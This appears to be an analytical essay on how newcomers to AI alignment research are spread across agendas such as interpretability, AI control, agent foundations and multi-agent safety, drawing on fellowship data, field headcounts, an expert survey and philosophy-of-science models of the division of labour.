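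Myers estimated the cost in an earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). A funder had to offer four times as much money, or about $1 million more a year, to get a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, which Myers described as a small difference in practice. The published abstract says only that the amount is substantial. It adds that targeted grants may still be worth the cost, because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

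In alignment, this probably applies more to mentors than to fellows, because newcomers have less earlier work to give up. A funder who thinks an agenda has too few mentors may find it expensive to move established researchers to it, so mentor supply could take years to respond to a change in priorities. Senior people also change direction for reasons other than money. Nanda's team did so after its own disappointing results, without a fourfold increase in its budget.

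### Why researchers should not all choose the best approach

These studies help explain how a field's mix of topics becomes uneven, but not whether that is a problem. Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that a field can do better when its members do not all work on the approach they think most likely to succeed.

One of his examples, quoted in *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"*, concerns chemists in 1787. The evidence favours the old phlogiston theory of burning over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49, until an experiment reverses the numbers. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all switch theories almost at once, although both theories are nearly as plausible as before. The field would be safer with some chemists working on each theory.

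MATS gave a similar reason for spreading its mentors across agendas, but nobody assigns a whole field's researchers to agendas. A calculation with invented numbers shows how they might spread out anyway. Suppose ten researchers can choose between two approaches, A and B. A has a 60% chance of being the right one, and B has a 40% chance. Each person working on the right approach has a 20% chance of solving the problem, independently of the others.

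| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that someone solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 54% |
| 7 | 3 | 67% |
| 6 | 4 | 68% |
| 5 | 5 | 67% |

Kitcher pointed out that ambition can move researchers away from the crowded approach. Suppose everyone on a successful approach shares the credit equally. When all ten researchers work on A, each can expect 5.4% of the credit for a solution. Someone who moves to B alone can expect 8%, so an ambitious researcher has a reason to move. People keep moving until seven are on A and three are on B, which is almost the best split for the field, even though nobody was trying to help it.

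The best split of fellows across agendas is uneven, so a cohort with three times as many fellows on one agenda as on another isn't necessarily badly balanced. Fellows who adopt their mentors' agendas may spread out better than fellows who all judge for themselves and reach the same conclusion. But that requires roughly the right proportion of mentors on each agenda, and the way fellowships find mentors doesn't guarantee it.

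Kitcher's mechanism also depends on people getting credit for solving the problem. If funders and employers reward visible results instead, as Wentworth thinks they do in alignment, ambition will draw people towards whichever agenda produces results soonest. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argued that institutions, as well as individual incentives, affect how a scientific community divides its work. In alignment, program directors and funders can influence that division deliberately.

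*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models scientists exploring a range of possible approaches. Some are "followers", who build on what others have done, and some are "mavericks", who avoid it. The mavericks made the followers more productive, and a mixture of the two was ideal in many kinds of research. By this reasoning, it's fine for most fellows to work on established agendas, as long as the field also supports enough people who don't.

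### How far this applies to fellowships

Fellowship mentors probably have more influence than doctoral advisers over what a newcomer works on first, but less over what the newcomer does for the rest of their career.

The biggest reason is that the main MATS program lasts 10 to 12 weeks, whereas German mathematics students in Waldinger's study typically spent about three years on their dissertations. Fellows have less time to absorb a mentor's methods and opinions, so the lasting effect should be weaker. But they also have less time to find an independent question, which makes the mentor's influence on their first project stronger. The extension brings the fellowship closer to a doctorate in both respects.

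Alignment's small size makes mentor effects stronger. The Soviet influx increased the number of mathematicians in the United States by 1.1%. McAleese counted 600 technical alignment researchers in 2025, so the same increase would be about seven people, fewer than Nanda usually takes in one cohort. Fellows are beginners and the émigrés were experienced, so their influence isn't comparable, but one mentor can clearly increase the number of alignment researchers by a larger share than any single adviser could in mathematics.

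The effect is probably also stronger because alignment is a young field, so newcomers have fewer other places to learn an agenda. The German evidence suggests that people without professional networks depend most on those around them. This applies less to the many MATS fellows who already have careers and contacts elsewhere. Researchers arriving from machine learning, a much larger neighboring field, could also quickly dilute a founder's influence.

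Advisers have weaker lasting effects on choice of topic when researchers can switch topics easily. *Do Thesis Topics Matter* (2026), a survey-based study of 1,539 doctoral students, reports that Russian universities fix thesis topics early and that changing them later is difficult. A fellow, by contrast, can apply to a different stream for the next project. Someone who moves from interpretability to AI control can keep using many of the same models and much of the same software, but moving from either to agent foundations may require years of mathematics. A mentor's influence on the choice among experimental agendas should therefore fade faster than their influence on the choice between experimental and mathematical ones.

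Concentrated funding could strengthen prominent mentors' influence if the few funders relied on their advice, or weaken it if they deliberately paid for neglected agendas. The first seems somewhat more likely at present, because the people who mentor, select mentors and recommend grants in alignment overlap, whereas very few of the eminent life scientists sat on grant panels. But a funder with a large share of the money can change its priorities within a year. If newcomers are as flexible as they seem, and the funder could find people to teach them, it could redirect them at much lower cost than the NIH could redirect established scientists.

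## Do pipelines or judgments of value set the research mix?

Studies of older sciences show that a scientist's death or emigration can change who works on a subject, regardless of the subject's merits, but they can't show how much of alignment's research mix arose this way. People may instead choose agendas where they, or those who fund and advise them, think another researcher would do the most good. If so, an agenda's share of researchers should rise or fall soon after informed opinion about it changes. Another researcher should also be about equally valuable on every agenda, because people would keep moving to agendas where they would add more until the differences disappeared.

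If training pipelines set the mix instead, newcomers join whichever agendas have mentors, and some of them later become mentors there. This year's fellows should be spread across agendas much as last year's mentors were. An agenda would keep growing for a few years after experts lost confidence in it, because its mentors would still have places to fill.

It's also possible that pipelines reflect the judgments of a few people. A dozen advisors, a handful of funders and some prominent mentors decide which streams exist, and newcomers fill them. In that case, the mix could change within a cohort or two if a few of these people changed their minds, but it would barely change if hundreds of other researchers changed theirs.

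### What the best split would look like

Saying that an agenda has too many people requires some idea of the right number. Suppose the value of work on an agenda is its weight (how much progress on it matters) times the logarithm of its headcount. Each doubling of headcount then adds the same value, and one more person on an agenda with weight *w* and *n* people adds about *w*/*n*.

Whenever *w*/*n* is higher on one agenda than on another, moving someone to the first raises the total. The best split therefore makes *w*/*n* equal across agendas, so headcounts are proportional to weights. With 60 people and three agendas of weights 3, 2 and 1, the best split is 30, 20 and 10, and one more person would add 0.1 on any of them. If the split were 40, 15 and 5, the next person would add 0.075 on the first agenda and 0.2 on the third, so the first would be overcrowded.

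But the logarithm is only a guess. If value grew with the square root of headcount, returns would diminish more slowly, and the best split of the same 60 people would be proportional to the squares of the weights, or about 39, 17 and 4. Someone who assumed logarithmic returns would wrongly conclude from that split that the field was neglecting the third agenda.

Headcounts alone can't show whether a research mix is right, partly because people aren't interchangeable. A mathematician may get far more done on agent foundations than on interpretability, while most engineers would get far more done on interpretability. Some agendas may also need a minimum number of people before anyone makes progress, in which case one more person might add almost nothing and ten more might add a great deal.

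Some researchers doubt that anyone should choose research this way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced the change of approach by Neel Nanda's team. In the comments, Richard Ngo argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. Another commenter replied that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people. If Ngo is right, nobody can sensibly weigh fundamental research, and a field that followed the benchmark would do too little of it.

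### Headcounts compared with experts' priorities

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives the most detailed headcount, listing 67 active technical organisations with 604 staff in total. Adding up the rows by category gives 122 people in interpretability (20%) and 8 in agent foundations (1.3%). The largest category is miscellaneous, with 190 people.

The categories are crude because McAleese gave each organisation a single label. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, and all 30 at Google DeepMind, including Nanda's team, count as miscellaneous. These two errors nearly cancel out. Counting only 25 people at Anthropic, roughly the size of its interpretability team, and adding the eight on Nanda's team would give 115 interpretability researchers, or 19%. The figure for AI control is less reliable. McAleese counts 11 people, nearly all at Redwood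 Research, but several larger organisations that also work on control have other labels.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides the field by agenda instead. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and their staff estimates are wide ranges. They estimated that 100 to 200 people work on reverse-engineering models and 50 to 100 on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. For most of the theoretical agendas, the estimate is between 1 and 10. The reviewers gave no figure for agent foundations but named eight people who work on it, the same number McAleese counted.

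These ranges can't be added because the same person can appear under several agendas. The reviewers also said they mostly captured work that is easy to write up as a paper, so they may have missed more theorists than experimenters. Still, both sources show far more people in interpretability than in agent foundations, and no plausible correction would reverse that.

The best source on experts' priorities is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and others. Of the 515 researchers invited, most of whom had published on the areas in question, 53 took part. They rated research areas from 1 to 5 on how far solving an area's main problems would reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and on whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get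 a "promise" score, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question.

Because of its question about extra money, this seems to be the closest thing the field has to a survey of marginal value. The table compares its rankings with the two headcounts. The areas don't match exactly, so the last column gives the nearest ones.

| Agenda | McAleese's count | Arb Research's estimate | Rank of related areas among 76 |
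|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 100–200 on reverse engineering, 50–100 on sparse coding, and others | Validating and applying methods 13th; feature and circuit analysis 60th |
| Evaluations | 100 | More than 100 on capabilities, and others | Chemical, biological and nuclear risks 2nd; deception 3rd; cyberattacks 5th |
| AI control | 11 | 5–50 | Monitoring AI agents 4th; controlling untrusted models 15th |
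| Multi-agent safety | 11 | 10 on theory, 10–15 on tools | Evaluations 7th; security 8th; emergent behaviour 11th |
| Agent foundations | 8 | None given | Decision theory 53rd; embedded agency 59th |

Evaluations and agent foundations fit the view that judgments of value set the research mix. Experts rated evaluations highly, and many people work on them. The experts gave low scores to two agent foundations topics, decision theory and embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about), and few people work on either.

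Multi-agent safety, which concerns what happens when many AI systems interact, has far fewer researchers than it would if experts' opinions determined where people worked. Three of its areas ranked in the survey's top 11, yet it has under 2% of the researchers McAleese counted. People may not have had time to move after the survey, but by the end of 2025 Arb Research still found only 10 to 15 people working on each of the field's two branches.

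Experts thought well of applying interpretability methods and checking that they work, but ranked feature and circuit analysis 60th. This is the attempt to find the parts of a model that represent concepts and carry out computations. It makes up most of reverse engineering and sparse coding, the two interpretability agendas with the most people.

These rankings are uncertain, especially for feature and circuit analysis. Only six or seven people rated that area, and they disagreed more than raters did about any other area but one. If a single rater had changed an importance score from 1 to 5, the average would have risen from 3.4 to 4.0. Assuming the ratings were independent, the gap between the promise scores of feature and circuit analysis and applied interpretability is about twice the standard error, so a real difference is likely but far from certain. The scores for model organisms, which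 ranked 22nd, are more reliable because 14 people rated that area.

Even perfect ratings would not determine how many people each area should have. A five-point scale can't express the view that one area matters ten times as much as another, so the similar promise scores for feature and circuit analysis (10.86) and embedded agency (10.96) don't show that the two deserve similar numbers of researchers. If returns to additional researchers are logarithmic, McAleese's ratio of 122 interpretability researchers to 8 in agent foundations is right for someone who gives interpretability about 15 times the weight. If returns follow a square root, four times the weight is enough, which plenty of researchers would give it, though few would go as high as 15.

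Where headcounts and opinions agree, it is also hard to tell which caused the other. People who have spent years on evaluations tend to think evaluations are important, partly because those who disagreed have left. The survey invited people who had published on each area and encouraged them to rate the areas they knew, so the ratings of an agenda with many researchers could easily have come from people who already favoured it. About half of the respondents who gave their background were academics, which may have limited this effect, since fewer academics would have come through the fellowships.

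O'Brien and colleagues warned of a kind of pipeline problem, in which funders and newcomers who lack better guidance might crowd into the most visible labs and the prevailing kinds of research. Their figures for multi-agent safety are some of the best evidence that this has happened, although they did not compare their rankings with headcounts.

### After leading researchers changed their minds

A change of opinion is more informative than an opinion at a single point in time, because one can check what happened next. In interpretability, for example, Nanda's team published disappointing results on sparse autoencoders in March 2025 and announced a wider change of approach that December.

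Some experts had doubts before then. O'Brien and colleagues collected their ratings between December 2024 and 4 March 2025, so few if any of the experts who gave feature and circuit analysis low scores could have been following Nanda's team. These experts may have influenced the field more than the team did, or they may have had no influence until a prominent group agreed with them. The dates can't settle this, but they do show that informed opinion didn't change all at once.

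Nanda's public change of view also can't have caused most of the fall in interpretability's share at MATS, because most of it came before the announcements. In summer 2026, more than a year after the disappointing results, about a quarter of the program's empirical streams were still on interpretability, not counting Nanda's.

These streams' preference for applicants with strong mathematics is weak evidence that they changed their methods less than Nanda did. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026), mathematical skill had a coefficient of 1.16 for interpretability, but close to zero for capability evaluations and for control and oversight. If the interpretability streams had all switched to the simplest tools that worked, their mentors would probably value mathematics less. But mentors may also value mathematics as a sign of general ability, and the analysis has no earlier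 cohort for comparison.

The topics of papers also seem to have changed slowly. Arb Research listed 44 publications on sparse coding from the year to November 2025, more than on any other agenda except red-teaming. It listed three on pragmatic interpretability, including the announcement by Nanda's team. The field seems to have kept working on sparse coding anyway, but a paper published in summer 2025 may have begun in 2024. Several of the 44 were also critical of the method, including one that Nanda co-wrote. A fair test would count papers by the month the work started and continue through 2026.

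Arb Research estimated that 30 to 60 people were working on pragmatic interpretability by late 2025, which would be fast growth for a newly named agenda. The number is doubtful, though, because the entry for "other interpretability" has the same range and the same ten names, including the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The reviewers probably split one group in two and kept the same details for both. Some of the people listed had also been doing practical work for years before the term "pragmatic interpretability" was used.

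General interest in mechanistic interpretability does not seem to have collapsed. More than 600 people attended a workshop on it in 2025 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno) then proposed another, with a program meant to encourage debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches. So by then many people had at least heard the arguments for changing direction. Attendance doesn't show what they were working on, because a crowded workshop is as likely to contain sceptics and curious outsiders as committed researchers.

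There is even less evidence on jobs. AI safety job listings tend to have labels for skills, such as research or information security, not agendas. Nobody appears to have published a count of interpretability vacancies before and after March 2025.

A slow response would not prove that pipelines were responsible, because each agenda's share of a field's total headcount changes slowly under any explanation. Suppose interpretability has 120 of 600 researchers, the field grows by 21% a year, and nobody leaves or switches. If interpretability's share of newcomers suddenly fell from 20% to 10%, its share of the whole field would be about 18% after one year and 17% after two. McAleese's estimates are too rough to detect a change of that size. Data on newcomers and new jobs would test the timing better, because the same change would be obvious there.

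Opinions can also be slow to change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team thought it had made significant mistakes in its research on sparse autoencoders. It had mainly measured how accurately they reconstructed a model's internal state, without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful. For the first six months after Anthropic published its early results with the method, the team felt it had learned little about whether the method would give researchers an interpretable picture of a model. It made progress by trying the method on practical tasks. If other groups used the same measures, they could have stayed with sparse autoencoders through 2024 because they didn't know better, not because their mentors had places to fill.

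Nanda's case also has the drawback that he is both a leading source of opinion about interpretability and the mentor with one of its largest streams. When he changed his mind, opinion and the training on offer changed together, so if his new fellows do practical work, that fits all three explanations equally well. A better test would be an agenda on which most outside experts changed their minds but the mentors didn't, or the reverse.

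### Whether the fall at MATS reached the wider field

MATS is the only program with anything like a series of figures for interpretability's share, and those figures fall steeply. If pipelines set the field's mix, interpretability's share should eventually fall elsewhere too.

A change in MATS's research mix would take a while to shift the field's. If MATS had kept 44% of its winter 2024-25 cohort on interpretability, 34 of the 77 fellows would have worked on it instead of 18. With the same gap in two cohorts a year, and 80% of fellows staying in the field and on the same agenda, the field would gain about 26 fewer interpretability researchers a year. That is a lot for one program, since McAleese counted only 122 interpretability researchers in total.

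But new employers were growing at the same time. Six of the interpretability organisations in McAleese's table started in 2024, the year MATS decided it had too much interpretability. By 2025 they had 57 staff, almost half of the interpretability total, with 29 of them at the company Goodfire. Some of these people must have come from other interpretability jobs, so the field gained fewer than 57. Even so, the cut at MATS more likely slowed interpretability's growth than reversed it.

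People who didn't get a place at MATS could learn the subject elsewhere, such as in Anthropic's fellowship or Nanda's online phase. So one program's share can fall by half while the number of newcomers to the agenda barely changes.

No one can check this directly, because there is no earlier breakdown of the field that matches McAleese's. Arb Research has reviewed the field three years running, but in 2025 it changed its categories and included about 800 links, up from 300 the year before, partly because it looked harder. The reviewers described the new list of agendas as "less charisma-based" and more about types of solution. Apparently it had once been natural to divide the field partly by its leading personalities, as one would expect if founders had shaped it.

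### Company demand, costs and tractability

Other causes could produce much the same mix even without fellowships or judgments of marginal value. The biggest is probably demand from AI companies. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, the routine training that makes companies' models behave as intended. That is nearly as many as McAleese counted in the whole technical field. Companies employ them because their products need the work, and presumably recruit many of them from ordinary machine learning.

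Adding 500 people to McAleese's total would cut interpretability's share from 20% to 11%. How much pipelines matter therefore depends on who counts as an alignment researcher. Fellowships may strongly influence the few hundred people in nonprofits and specialised safety teams but have almost no influence on the much larger groups that prepare models for release.

Company demand is partly tied to researchers' own preferences. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he very rarely gets to decide what anybody works on, because researchers work on what they want to. That is surely an exaggeration, but if it is even partly true, some of a company's apparent demand for an agenda reflects the preferences of the people it has already hired.

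The cost of research matters too. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, measures that control access to AI systems scored 4.75 out of 5 for importance, among the highest of any area, but only 2.75 for tractability. Several other kinds of security engineering had a similar gap. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that such work probably needs larger, multi-year programs. McAleese counted only 21 people in AI security. A shortage of mentors could explain the small number, but so could the expense of the work, even if everyone agreed it was important.

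Access to models has a similar effect. Outsiders can examine the internals of open models but usually not of a company's best models, so an agenda that depends on the best models will grow mainly inside companies, however highly outsiders rate it. Computing costs probably restrict independent researchers more than fellows, whose programs often cover those costs. In the survey, 31 people prioritised forecasting, evaluating or monitoring dangerous capabilities, and five of them volunteered that the main obstacle was a lack of money for talented staff. More mentors wouldn't remove that obstacle, and neither would a higher opinion of the work unless funders shared it.

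Real tractability is the hardest of these causes to separate from the rest. If an agenda is a good place to make progress, its researchers will get results, experts will rate it highly, companies will hire for it, and its mentors will attract funding, so every theory of why it grew will seem correct. John Wentworth's account, in which people stay wherever they can get visible results, predicts nearly the same pattern for agendas that are merely easy.

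Emergent misalignment shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. Researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in many other ways. Arb Research listed this as a new agenda in 2025, and already counted 17 publications and between 10 and 50 people. That growth was much too fast for the agenda's own fellows to have become its mentors. People may have moved to it because how narrow training changes a model's general behaviour is important for inner alignment. They may equally have moved because the experiments were quick to repeat and likely to produce a paper.

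### The best case for each explanation

The argument that pipelines set the mix is strongest for agendas that experts rate low but many people work on, or the reverse. Feature and circuit analysis kept its people despite a low ranking, and it had an established supply of mentors, courses, tools and employers. Multi-agent safety ranked high but had few established places to learn it. We would expect this pattern if newcomers went where someone could teach them.

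The simple version of this explanation implies gradual change, but the research mix at MATS changed quickly. Mechanistic interpretability's share roughly doubled in six months, and interpretability's share then halved in a year. Fellows usually need several years to become mentors, so the supply of mentors may have limited what MATS could do, but the mentors from one year did not determine the mix in the next.

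AI control, which began at Redwood Research, is the best example for the view that judgments of value matter more than pipelines. By early 2025, Google DeepMind and staff at the UK AI Security Institute had endorsed it, and O'Brien and colleagues' survey respondents ranked related areas 4th and 15th. Headcount rose quickly alongside opinion, with the share of oversight and control at MATS roughly doubling in 18 months. Similarly, agent foundations declined after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lost faith in technical research.

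Control is also the best example of a few people's judgments spreading through a pipeline. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research helped develop the agenda, mentors fellows at MATS, and was one of the 12 advisors who rated its prospective mentors for winter 2024-25. O'Brien and colleagues list Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among Redwood's funders, and both were also among MATS's main donors. A small number of people could therefore have produced the agenda's growth without the wider group of experts in the survey. That doesn't mean the growth was undeserved, since those experts liked the agenda too.

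This third explanation fits the record at MATS better than either of the others alone, since a few staff and advisors changed the program's research mix within a year. It fits less well outside MATS, because that small circle could not have stopped Goodfire from hiring, and the hundreds of people on companies' post-training teams don't need its approval.

Even the evidence comes partly from the same circle. McAleese thanked Ryan Kidd of MATS for data on organisations. Arb Research had funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and asked Nanda, Wentworth and about 50 other safety researchers to check its work. Consulting knowledgeable people is sensible, but an agenda that none of them knew about would be missing from both the headcounts and the fellowships.

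### Tests that could separate them

Multi-agent safety offers a fairly easy way to test this. Outside experts rated the subject highly just before MATS added new advisors for summer 2025, two of whom work on it. If a few people's judgments drive the research mix, the number of multi-agent streams should have jumped once more advisors supported the subject. If pipelines drive the mix, the number should have grown only as fast as existing mentors could train successors. MATS has the records to check this but has not published the subject's share separately.

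Another test is what happens when an agenda unexpectedly loses a mentor for personal reasons, because the agenda's value would not have changed. If judgments of value set the mix, program staff and funders should find a replacement or send people to learn the subject elsewhere, and the agenda's share of research should recover. If mentor supply sets it, the share should stay low for years. A single case could easily mislead, so the test would need a dozen or more from several fellowships.

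Comparing new hires would help separate the effect of fellowships from that of employers' demand. Suppose an organisation hires 20 people in a year, half from fellowships and half from universities or other companies. If the organisation's needs determine what people work on, the two halves should be spread similarly across agendas. If the former fellows are concentrated on their mentors' agendas and the others are not, training has had its own effect.

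The most direct test would ask a panel of researchers every year where the next 100 newcomers should go, and record where they actually went. One could then estimate how closely newcomers follow each influence with a simple equation:

newcomers' share = *a* × mentors' share last year + (1 − *a*) × share the panel recommended

Suppose an agenda had 20% of last year's mentors, the panel recommended it for 10% of newcomers, and 18% joined it. Then *a* would be 0.8, and newcomers would have followed the mentors much more than the panel. Estimating *a* reliably would take data on many agendas over several years. It would also require separate figures for companies' hiring, which could push newcomers in either direction.

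The choice of panel would matter as much as the equation. Mentors' shares already reflect the opinions of the advisors who picked them, so a panel of those advisors would probably agree with the shares whatever the rest of the field thought. Asking the same question of the advisors and, separately, of researchers who had no part in selection would show whose opinions newcomers had followed.
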